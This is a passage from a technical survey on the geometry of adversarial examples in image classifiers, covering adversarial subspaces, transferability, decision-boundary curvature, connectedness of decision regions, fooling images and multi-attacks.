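The paper prints the reciprocal of the right-hand side. This appears to be a slip, because longer perturbations would then need better alignment.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared alignments of perpendicular directions with the gradient add up to at most 1. If k directions each have an alignment of at least a, then k · a² is at most 1, so k is at most 1/a², rounded down. With a = 0.15, there can be up to 44 such directions.

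This number can always be reached, unless it exceeds the number of dimensions. The diagonal of a cube makes the same angle with each of the three edges at its corner, and its alignment with each edge is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Similarly, if the diagonal of a k-dimensional cube lies along the gradient, the k edges at its corner give perpendicular directions, each with an alignment of 1/√k. Since g is unknown in practice, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values, tested the resulting directions on the network and kept the set with the most successes.

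They used perturbations of length 5 on MNIST digits and counted how many of the directions that fooled the first network also fooled a second one of the same general type. They also tested random mixtures of the directions, rescaled to length 5.

| MNIST networks | Directions found, on average | Directions that transferred | Mixtures that fooled the first network | Mixtures that fooled the second network |
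|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 adversarial directions on the fully connected network. Mixtures of these directions also succeeded, which suggests that the space between them is adversarial too. A linear loss predicts this for mixtures with positive weights, because they are at least as well aligned with the gradient as the directions they combine. It also predicts that reversing a direction lowers the loss. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), adversarial perturbations may form a cone. They are not strictly a subspace, because a subspace always includes the zero perturbation, which leaves the label unchanged.

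The count depends on the perturbation length allowed, e. If the boundary is flat and at distance D, each direction needs an alignment of D/e, so there are (e/D)² perpendicular directions, and doubling the length quadruples the count. Even a linear classifier has 44 perpendicular adversarial directions when e is 6.7 times the distance to its boundary. A high count therefore shows that the attacker can go far past the boundary in a broad region, which fits the linear account, but it does not show that the classifier has that many separate weaknesses.

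However, one flat boundary may not explain the whole count. For a deeper fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction. A flat boundary at that distance would allow only nine perpendicular directions of length 5. Digits much closer to the boundary and boundaries with other classes would both raise the average number of directions.

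Some of the directions were also not perpendicular. After adding a perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which changes the perturbation's direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated this step on 100 MNIST digits and found that no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular. MNIST is especially prone to this problem because over 80% of the pixel values in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1.

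*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extends the method to the L-infinity norm and to ImageNet. The extended method starts with the fast gradient sign perturbation and flips the signs of different sets of pixel changes, chosen so that the resulting perturbations are perpendicular to each other. To get 100 directions, each perturbation keeps 55% of the original signs and flips 45%. On Inception v3, the search found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the 500 test images.

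A low count can occur even when misclassified inputs lie close to an image. When the same network had trained on one-step adversarial examples, the search at the larger size limits found no directions for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the others. Yet the strongest attack transferred from other networks gave this network an error rate of 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for a one-step attack that used its own gradient. This indicates that misclassified inputs were still nearby, but the network's gradient no longer pointed toward them.

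### Adding perpendicular directions one at a time

Paiton and colleagues searched for short perturbations without assuming a linear loss. Their method uses an optimizer to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest such perturbation perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. Every altered image must stay within the valid pixel range, so pixel values don't need to be clipped afterwards. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best direction available at each step and never revises earlier choices.

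Paiton and colleagues applied the search to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two copies of a ResNet-50 network, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially with perturbations of length 0.5. The search found 50 directions for every image on both networks and stopped there only to limit computation. The table, calculated from the accuracies they report, shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given L2 length along the 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th directions. For scale, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step gives a length of 0.22.

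| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had ten perpendicular directions in which a change of little more than one brightness step per value was enough to cause misclassification. The distance to misclassification grew slowly up to the 50th direction, with the largest increases among the first few. Even the 50th perturbation was hard to see. Adversarial training pushed the boundary several times further away, and the perturbations needed to cross it became noticeable from about the 20th direction. One perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first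 glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

The boundary can be close along each of 50 axes but far away in directions between them. Paiton and colleagues therefore picked 100 random directions within each subspace and searched along each one for the boundary. The distances again grew smoothly with the number of dimensions. For one image, the average distance in the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093, which is less than half a brightness step per value. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the axes than along them.

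These averages probably make the boundary look closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, and distant points are more likely to fall outside it. The share of sampled directions with a boundary point in range could be as low as 40% for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The results on MNIST were rather different. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. On the ordinary MNIST network, a perturbation of length 2 was enough to cause misclassification for about 98% of digits along the 1st direction, but for only about 15% along the 5th. The slow growth on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a general property of neural networks. Both datasets consist of small images, and nobody has run this search on ImageNet-sized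 photographs.

### The wrong classes nearby

The 50 directions also show which wrong classes surround an image. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes with entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. The maximum would be 2.20 with natural logarithms.

Adversarial training usually made the mix more varied. On ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, and the average over all ten rose from 1.52 to 1.70. Deer had the largest rise, from 1.41 to 1.98, while ships fell from 1.74 to 1.39. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the classes near an image become less closely related to it in meaning. The effect is small, however, and each class had only ten images. On WideResNet-70-16, entropy rose for six classes, and the average went from 1.59 to 1.66.

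### What fifty close directions imply

The greedy search and the gradient-aligned method would give very different results for the same flat boundary. The gradient-aligned method spreads its directions evenly around the shortest route, so it finds k directions that each reach the boundary at a distance of D√k. The greedy search takes the shortest route itself as its first direction. Every direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary, so the search stops after one direction.

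A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each wrong class. Each greedy step uses up one boundary, so the search can find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. At least six of the 50 lead to the same wrong class, so either the boundary with that class bends around the image or that class lies close to the image on several sides. The 50 directions are stronger evidence than a high gradient-aligned count, because nine flat boundaries cannot produce them.

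Earlier greedy searches had found very few directions. Tramèr and colleagues tried two on a fully connected MNIST network and found averages of 1.00 and 2.58. The better of the two searched only the small piece of input space around each digit where the network is exactly linear, so it could not find bends further out.

The boundary can curve sharply. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median distance for the 10th direction was less than 2.5 times the median for the 1st. If a boundary at a distance D curves like a circle and meets a perpendicular direction at 2.5D, the circle's radius is only about 3.6D. Fawzi and colleagues' proof of their law for random subspaces requires a boundary that curves far less than this. The law can still hold in practice, because 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and a random subspace has only a small component along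 any particular few. The effect of random restrictions is also fairly predictable in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), where a single rescaling of the size limit makes the results for attacks on different numbers of randomly chosen MNIST pixels largely line up. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat along random directions and still bend sharply along a few dozen others. Paiton and colleagues, who measured curvature directly, also found that it was more extreme in their adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

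The greedy distances are upper limits because the optimizer may miss a shorter perturbation, and an early choice can rule out a better set later. The true number of close directions could therefore be higher than the search found. The search also stopped at 50 directions, so it doesn't show how many close directions there are in total.

Another experiment supports the idea that close directions are special. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a network's trained weights to identify a small subspace for each input. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. But the attacker could not search for new perturbations after the removal. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest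 that such a search could still succeed in the remaining directions, with somewhat longer perturbations.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because the adversarial regions of two networks have many dimensions and so are likely to overlap. But the number of dimensions alone cannot explain transfer. Two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional MNIST space would almost surely meet only at the original image, yet about 25 of the 44 directions transferred, so the two networks must have learned similar boundaries.

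Their distance measurements support this. They trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, then moved from each digit towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class, and a random point with another label. In most cases, the decision boundaries of two models were closer to each other than the digit was to either. For a pair of neural networks, the first boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to fool the first network would therefore often fool both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop perturbations of length 5 from fooling both.

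Models can, however, have different boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but the quadratic model relied on it. Small changes could still fool both models, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

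*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five labelled correctly. The average cosine between the gradients of two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. If transfer required similar gradients, adversarial examples should rarely have transferred between these networks. The table shows how often networks still gave the correct label. For the three attacks, it covers only networks other than the one attacked. Size is the root mean square change per value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

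| Change to the photographs | Size | Photographs still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimised perturbation | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84 to 100% |
| Large optimised perturbation | 22.5 to 23.8 | 5 to 39% |
| One step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 7 to 25% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 67 to 86% |

These results are consistent once the size of the perturbations is considered. The cosine between the gradients of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet was 0.02, so a step along VGG-16's gradient moves a photograph towards a flat GoogLeNet boundary by about 2% of the step's length. To cross it, the step must be about 50 times as long as GoogLeNet's own minimal perturbation. DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's length, so the step would need to be about 9.5%. A change of 23 levels is large enough, at about 18% of the length of a mid-grey picture, but a change of 1.6 levels is only about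 1%. This calculation is rough, because the cosine is an average and real boundaries are not flat over such distances, but it agrees with the sizes at which transfer appeared.

Liu and colleagues also drew the boundaries of all five networks in a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. The plane's axes were VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The regions with the correct label had closely matching outlines across the networks. A boundary was much closer to the photograph along the gradient, both forwards and backwards, than along the random direction. VGG-16's correct region had a small hole that the other networks lacked, and adversarial examples inside such a hole would not transfer to them.

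The networks agreed less on the wrong class than on the outlines. When two networks both mislabelled an image altered along VGG-16's gradient, they chose the same wrong class in only 13 to 35% of cases. This is well above chance for 1,000 classes, but much lower than the 84.6% that Goodfellow and colleagues found for two models on MNIST.

Some directions cause misclassification in many networks, even though a single network's gradient barely points along them. Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations of about 17 levels against four networks at once. A fifth network, not used in the optimisation, labelled at most 6% of the altered photographs correctly.

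## The curvature and connectedness of decision regions

Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions around each CIFAR-10 image in which the decision boundary is close, which suggests that the boundary bends near photographs. Curvature measures how sharply it bends at a point, while connectedness describes whether a whole decision region is one piece or many separate ones. The two are largely independent, so a region can be in one piece and still come very close to photographs of other classes.

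### Curvature and its sign

In a two-dimensional drawing, a dot can represent the image and a line above it the boundary, with the nearest point on the line a distance D directly above the dot. If the line is straight, its curvature is zero. If it bends, the size of its curvature at the nearest point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the line best there. The curvature is positive if the line bends down around the dot like a dome, and negative if it bends up and away on both sides, so that the wrong region bulges towards the image.

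The sign of the curvature matters when an attacker moves sideways instead of straight up toward the nearest boundary point, which is a distance D from the image. A flat boundary runs parallel to the sideways path, and a negatively curved one bends away from it. A positively curved boundary, shaped like a dome of radius R, meets the path at a distance of √(2RD − D²), so with D = 1 and R = 5, the attacker crosses after 3 units. R cannot be smaller than D, because another boundary point would then be closer to the image.

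For images with n pixel values, the decision boundary is a surface of n − 1 dimensions. A plane that contains the shortest route from an image to the boundary and one direction v along the boundary intersects the boundary in a curve, as in the drawing. The curvature of this curve is the boundary's curvature in the direction v. The principal curvatures are the curvatures in n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary. The first direction has the highest curvature, the second has the highest among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

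To compute them, let F be the score of the image's own class minus the score of the rival class, so that F is zero on the boundary. Let H be the Hessian of F, the table of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient ∇F changes from point to point. For a direction v along the boundary, the curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖)

For example, if the image's region is a ball of radius r, F can be r² − ‖x‖². Then vᵀHv is −2‖v‖², the gradient has length 2r at the boundary, and κ is 1/r in every direction. Subtracting the two scores in the opposite order would flip the sign of κ.

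The formula needs care with ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere because they bend only where their linear pieces meet. Researchers either estimate the curvature from how much the gradient changes over a short distance or, like Paiton and colleagues, train networks with smooth units.

### A few curved directions

Deep networks can have very curved decision boundaries. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) showed in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that the curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks with random weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied trained networks in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), revised as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). They computed the principal curvatures of the boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks,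 LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. The few large ones included both signs, but negative curvature predominated, so on average the wrong region bulges slightly towards the image.

The boundary's curvature has the opposite sign when measured from the other side, so the boundary bends around an image that DeepFool has just moved across it. The sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of altered ones on LeNet, and 94% and 93% on NiN. The table with these figures swaps the two signs, but negative curvature marks an original in both the text and the detection algorithm. A similar test on GoogLeNet detected adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy, which suggests that ImageNet networks share the negative bias. The test was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times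 as long, because it relies on the shape of the boundary very close to the image.

The directions along which the decision boundary curves most are partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions at 100 training images and extracted the ones the images had in common. Near new images, the boundary was again much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. The leading shared directions look like small striped patches. The table shows how much of the length of various image changes lies in the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions.

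| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random perturbation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pattern that shifts the picture slightly | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The random value matches the √(200/3,072), or about 0.25, expected by chance. Adversarial perturbations have a much larger share of their length in the subspace, but still only 36 to 41% of their squared length. The shared directions therefore account for a large part of the weakness, but not all of it. Noise inside the subspace also changed more labels than equally strong noise outside it.

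The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, but it is closely related to directions that run along the boundary. This is probably because, where a surface bends in some direction, its perpendicular tilts towards that direction as one moves along it. The shortest perturbations for different images would then differ mostly along the curved directions.

Shared curvature also helps to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change the labels of most images they are added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, used 100 images to find a subspace in which LeNet's boundary is positively curved for most images. Random patterns from this subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change the labels of most images. Patterns chosen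 from the perpendiculars to the boundary, without using curvature, worked less well. These results fit the dome in the drawing, where a sideways move crosses the boundary only if the curvature is positive. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN also shared some directions, which may partly explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

A boundary can have negative curvature on average and still be vulnerable in this way, because the average covers thousands of directions and an attacker needs only a few with positive curvature.

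### Corrected formulas and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues derived the curvature formula from differential geometry and tested it and earlier versions on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. Their method was accurate to within rounding error, but two earlier ones were not. Poole and colleagues' formula gives n values for a surface that has only n − 1 principal curvatures. In ten dimensions with r = 1, its average error was 0.1, exactly what one extra zero among ten values would cause. For a CIFAR-10 image, one extra zero among 3,072 values would hardly matter.

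The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150 on the same sphere. The formula is meant to remove the gradient's direction from the Hessian, but it does not first scale the gradient to length 1. The same expression appears in the 2018 paper. If the code also left out the scaling, some of the published principal curvatures could be wrong. Paiton and colleagues say the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their cases. The faulty step affects only the gradient's direction, so the curvature along any direction within the boundary is the same in every version, apart from its sign.

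The new measurements support the main findings. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of a smooth-unit ResNet-50's decision boundary at ten points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and their average tended to be negative after ordinary training. The boundary was also more curved between a test image and its adversarial example than between two test images.

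Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, with a larger effect near the images. It made less difference in random subspaces, where the boundary already had little curvature. A smaller test with ten images on WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results. Training method mattered more for curvature than network design or test accuracy did.

Flatter boundaries thus go together with robustness, but it is harder to say whether flattening causes it. Curvature is the inverse of a length, so if training moved the boundary four times as far from the images and enlarged it in proportion, every curvature would fall to a quarter with no change in shape. Adversarial training does move the boundary several times further away, so some of the measured flattening may come from this change in scale. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would separate the effect of scale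 from changes in shape.

### Paths within a region

A region is connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points without leaving it. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that tries to build such a path between two points with the same label:

1. Take the midpoint between the two points. If it has another label, move it by the shortest perturbation that can be found into the right region.
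2. Check the labels along the straight lines from the midpoint to each end, at steps of about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images.
3. If either line leaves the region, repeat the procedure on each half.

They ran it on CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings. The first setting paired two photographs with the same label, such as "puma". In the second, one point was an adversarial example, made by altering a photograph of something else until the network labelled it "puma". In the third, one point was random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar.

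The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. A single bend halfway along would add that much length if it lay off the straight line by 0.7% of the distance between the endpoints.

This is strong evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. The ones tested belong to the same region as ordinary photographs of the class they are mistaken for. Labels could still change between the sampled points, although Fawzi and colleagues consider their sampling conservative. Testing a few thousand pairs also cannot rule out small pockets that no test image or attack happens to reach.

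Connected regions need not be convex. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and therefore every weighted average of any number of its points. On three ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more such images usually lost it.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set the stricter condition that the class keep a probability of at least 99.9% along the path. They found such paths for every example they tried on GoogLeNet, but the paths from a photograph to an adversarial example given the same label needed more bends. They also measured how high the loss rose along the straight line joining the two images in each pair, using 5,000 pairs of photographs and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example.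 The median peak was 1.79 between two photographs, which corresponds to a class probability of 17%, and 5.99 between a photograph and an adversarial example, which corresponds to 0.25%.

The connectedness of decision regions may not come from training. In a network with random weights, Vrabel and colleagues joined two synthetic inputs with a path of four straight segments. They suggest an explanation from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid link up. In many dimensions, each cell has so many neighbours that cells with the same label almost always form a connected route. Their argument is only a proof sketch for untrained networks, and it assumes that neighbouring cells get their labels independently, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

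### Filling loops with surfaces

A connected region can still have a hole through it. In a room with a pillar from floor to ceiling, you can walk between any two spots, but a loop of string around the pillar cannot shrink to a point. A region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of some surface, like a soap film on a wire, that lies entirely inside the region.

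Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tried to construct these surfaces. They used the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues to join four images with the same label into a loop, then stretched a four-sided patch across it. If any point on a grid over the patch had the wrong label, they divided the patch into four, moved any new corner with a wrong label back into the region, and checked again. They also accepted a patch without checking its interior once its corners had the right label and differed by at most half a brightness step, averaged over all pixel values.

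The method filled all 6,000 loops tested, 1,000 on each of six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. The number of patches needed varied greatly. The first patch was enough for 41.5% of loops on Swin-T but only 6.5% on DenseNet-121, where the average surface needed about 24,000 patches.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the method filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The other 643 loops reached the limit on subdivision, which does not prove that they cannot be filled. A random network gives nearly every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün first subtracted each class's average score to obtain a variety of regions. This adjustment changes the classifier, so training may not account for the whole difference between the trained and random networks.

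To test whether the method could detect a real hole, they applied it to an artificial region with a ring-shaped cross-section. The method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a brightness step or more. When the radius was a quarter of a step or less, it accepted a surface that passed straight over the hole. The limit could differ for a real network's regions, so the 6,000 successes show only that the method found no obstruction at this resolution.

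Some of the accepted surfaces leave their region in places. A closer check of two Swin-T surfaces found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in patches accepted because they were small. With a finer limit of an eighth of a brightness step, the method filled 118 of 121 loops and failed to repair a corner in the other three.

The paths and surfaces may also leave the range of valid images. A mixture of valid images is always valid, because each of its pixel values lies between the values being mixed. But moving a point back into its region can push a pixel below black or above full brightness. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined, no single repair moved a corner by more than about a twentieth of a brightness step, so pixels probably leave the valid range only slightly. Still, the results apply to the space of all number arrays, and do not prove that a region stays connected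 when only valid images are allowed, let alone only realistic photographs.

### How a connected region can be close to every image

A decision region can be connected even if every point in it is vulnerable, meaning close to a point with another label. Connectedness requires only that some path within the region, however winding, joins any two of its points. In a wet sponge, for example, the solid and the water are each one connected piece, yet all of the solid is within a few millimetres of water.

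A linear classifier can have adversarial examples even though its boundary is flat and the region on each side is convex, with no holes. If the boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the photographs of both classes, a small perturbation can change the label of any of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, several regions can also approach the same image from different directions, and each can extend to the distant, ordinary photographs of its own class.

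The closeness of decision regions to one another may even help to keep each region connected. When a midpoint between two puma images has the wrong label, the path algorithm returns it to the "puma" region with a targeted adversarial perturbation. These perturbations are short, so the paths are nearly straight. If all mislabeled midpoints were far from the "puma" region, the algorithm would need long detours or might find no path.

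## The size of the region a classifier assigns to each class

A connected decision region could still be almost any size, from a thin layer around the photographs of its class to much of the input space. To find out, researchers study the confident class region, which contains every input that a classifier assigns to a class with more than a set probability, such as 50% or 90%. These regions cannot overlap, because the class probabilities add up to 1. According to one recent theory, adversarial examples exist because confident regions have far too many dimensions.

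### Fooling images

Fooling images show that confident regions extend far beyond photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for them with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the images looked like static, and the median confidence of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, reached only 21.59%. When it instead evolved small networks that calculate each pixel's colour from its position, the median reached 88.11% in a quarter as many generations. These small networks tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

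Many of these patterns contained a detail of the target class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes a baseball from the other 999 classes. It also divides the whole input space among the classes, so the region for "baseball" can be much larger than the area that baseball photographs occupy, and the classifier can assign very high confidence to points deep inside it.

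Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on newer networks and found that static had scored badly mainly because too few images had been tried. With 50,000 trial images per class instead of 8,000, AlexNet's median confidence in static rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. Their own method, also called SPOOF, is simpler. It starts with a black image and repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level, keeping the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table shows the results after 50,000 trials per class. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The other two networks are convolutional.

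| Network | Median confidence | Classes with a successful fooling image | Share of the image changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.6% |

One remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help a network for MNIST digits. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their three networks, and SPOOF again reached median confidences above 97% on all three when given three times as many trials. This is a weaker test of retraining than Nguyen and colleagues' because the final layer can only recombine features that the earlier layers compute.

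A similar search works on CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) changed an average of 0.29% of the values in a white image. The resulting images matched the captions of their target classes better than real photographs did, with an average cosine of 0.33 against 0.27. For 94.1% of them, the intended caption ranked first out of 1,000. The same number of random changes did no better than chance, and the search nearly always failed when it started from dense noise instead of a plain image.

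Blending a nearly blank image with a real photograph of its class usually made the match to that class worse before it recovered. The paper concludes that the nearly blank images lie in isolated pockets, but a dip in the match along a straight line shows only that the region is not convex. The earlier path experiments on classifiers found bent paths between images that straight lines failed to connect.

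Confident regions also extend far from individual photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so heavily that they are hard to recognise, although the network they were made for still labels every one correctly. The paper uses CLIP as a stand-in for a human viewer. At the largest perturbations, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell to 33%, compared with 61% for random noise of the same strength. CLIP is an imperfect stand-in, since it also matches nearly blank pictures to captions.

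### Cutting the space with random slices

Finding points in a region does not reveal how large the region is. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of each class's region by cutting through the input space with random flat slices. In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost surely miss each other, but a random line and plane almost surely meet. In general, two random flat sets with a and b dimensions almost surely meet in a D-dimensional space if a + b is at least D. If a slice needs d dimensions to meet a region reliably, the region behaves like a flat set with D − d dimensions, and d is called its co-dimension.

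The measurement has three steps:

1. Choose a training image from another class, and d random directions that are perpendicular to one another.
2. Search for the mixture of these directions that, when added to the image, gives the target class the highest probability.
3. Repeat with other images and directions, and find the value of d at which the probability typically reaches 50%.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so each confident region had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072.

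A real region is not flat, so its effective dimension needs a definition. Fort and colleagues take the set of directions from the starting image in which the region lies, and measure the extent of this set by its Gaussian width, w. By Gordon's theorem, a random d-dimensional slice will probably miss the region if w² is well below D − d, so they use w² as the effective dimension. A small, distant region has a low effective dimension even though it has some thickness in every direction.

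Even a linear classifier has confident regions of very high effective dimension. With ten classes, the target class wins when its score exceeds the nine others, and nine random directions are enough to set those nine score differences to any values if the search distance is unlimited. Every class of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier therefore has an effective dimension of at least 3,072 − 9 = 3,063. A value above 3,000 is expected from broad regions with fairly flat boundaries and does not require the complicated shapes that a deep network can produce.

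Networks that were wider or trained on more data had regions of higher dimension. Fort and colleagues also trained networks of 11 widths from 15 random starting points each. Those with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate on noisy images and on images with 15 other kinds of corruption, such as blur. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which classify new images no better than chance, had regions of lower dimension.

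Averaging the outputs of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, the co-dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. An ensemble is confident mostly where its members agree, so its confident region is roughly the overlap of theirs. Intersections of flat sets behave the same way, because each additional set removes more dimensions.

### One perturbation for a hundred images

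In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tried to estimate how many confident regions surround a single image. A multi-attack is one perturbation that makes a classifier assign each of many images a label chosen in advance. Fort found such perturbations for a ResNet-50 by gradient descent on the average loss over all the images, using random ImageNet classes as targets. With images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, a single perturbation succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

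The estimate assumes that N regions surround each image and that moving to one of them gives a random label. If there are C classes, a given perturbation produces the intended label for one image with probability 1/C. If the results for different images are independent, it produces all n intended labels with probability 1/Cⁿ. For one of the N possibilities to succeed, N must be about

N = Cⁿ

With 100 images and 1,000 classes, N is 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰. For comparison, the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10⁸⁰.

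Multi-attacks exist, but they require far fewer regions than that around each image. Suppose the label of one image depends only on whether a perturbation moves it left or right, and the label of another only on whether it moves up or down. Each image then has two regions around it, yet an attacker can produce all four combinations of labels by moving both images diagonally. With 100 such images, each with its own direction, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations but still only two regions around each image. Similarly, 1,000 regions around each of 100 images can produce up to 10³⁰⁰ combinations. The formula counts combinations of labels across images, so multi-attacks are compatible with a single connected region per class.

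For large images, a single perturbation also has enough adjustable values to give many images their chosen labels. To give an image a chosen label, the attacker has to raise one score above 999 others. If the scores change linearly and the gradients at different images are unrelated, a perturbation with 150,528 adjustable values can meet these 999 conditions for each of 150 images. This is close to the 160 that Fort reached, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the same calculation predicts that the number of images should grow in proportion to the number of pixels, and in Fort's experiments it grew roughly with the logarithm of the resolution.

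The regions may not be very close to the images either. Fort acknowledges that the largest pixel changes were well above 8/255, a common limit for attacks. In batches of 1,024 images, the optimiser could also focus on the easiest ones to attack, so the number of successes there probably overstates how many arbitrary images one perturbation can control.

Fort's experiments show how varied and how broad the regions can be. Fort found two perturbations that define a plane on which the regions labeled "turtle" and "daisy" form a drawing of a tortoise. Another perturbation changed the label of a bird photograph to "nematode", and the label stayed "nematode" when Fort made the perturbation up to about 160 times as strong.

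### Effective dimension from samples

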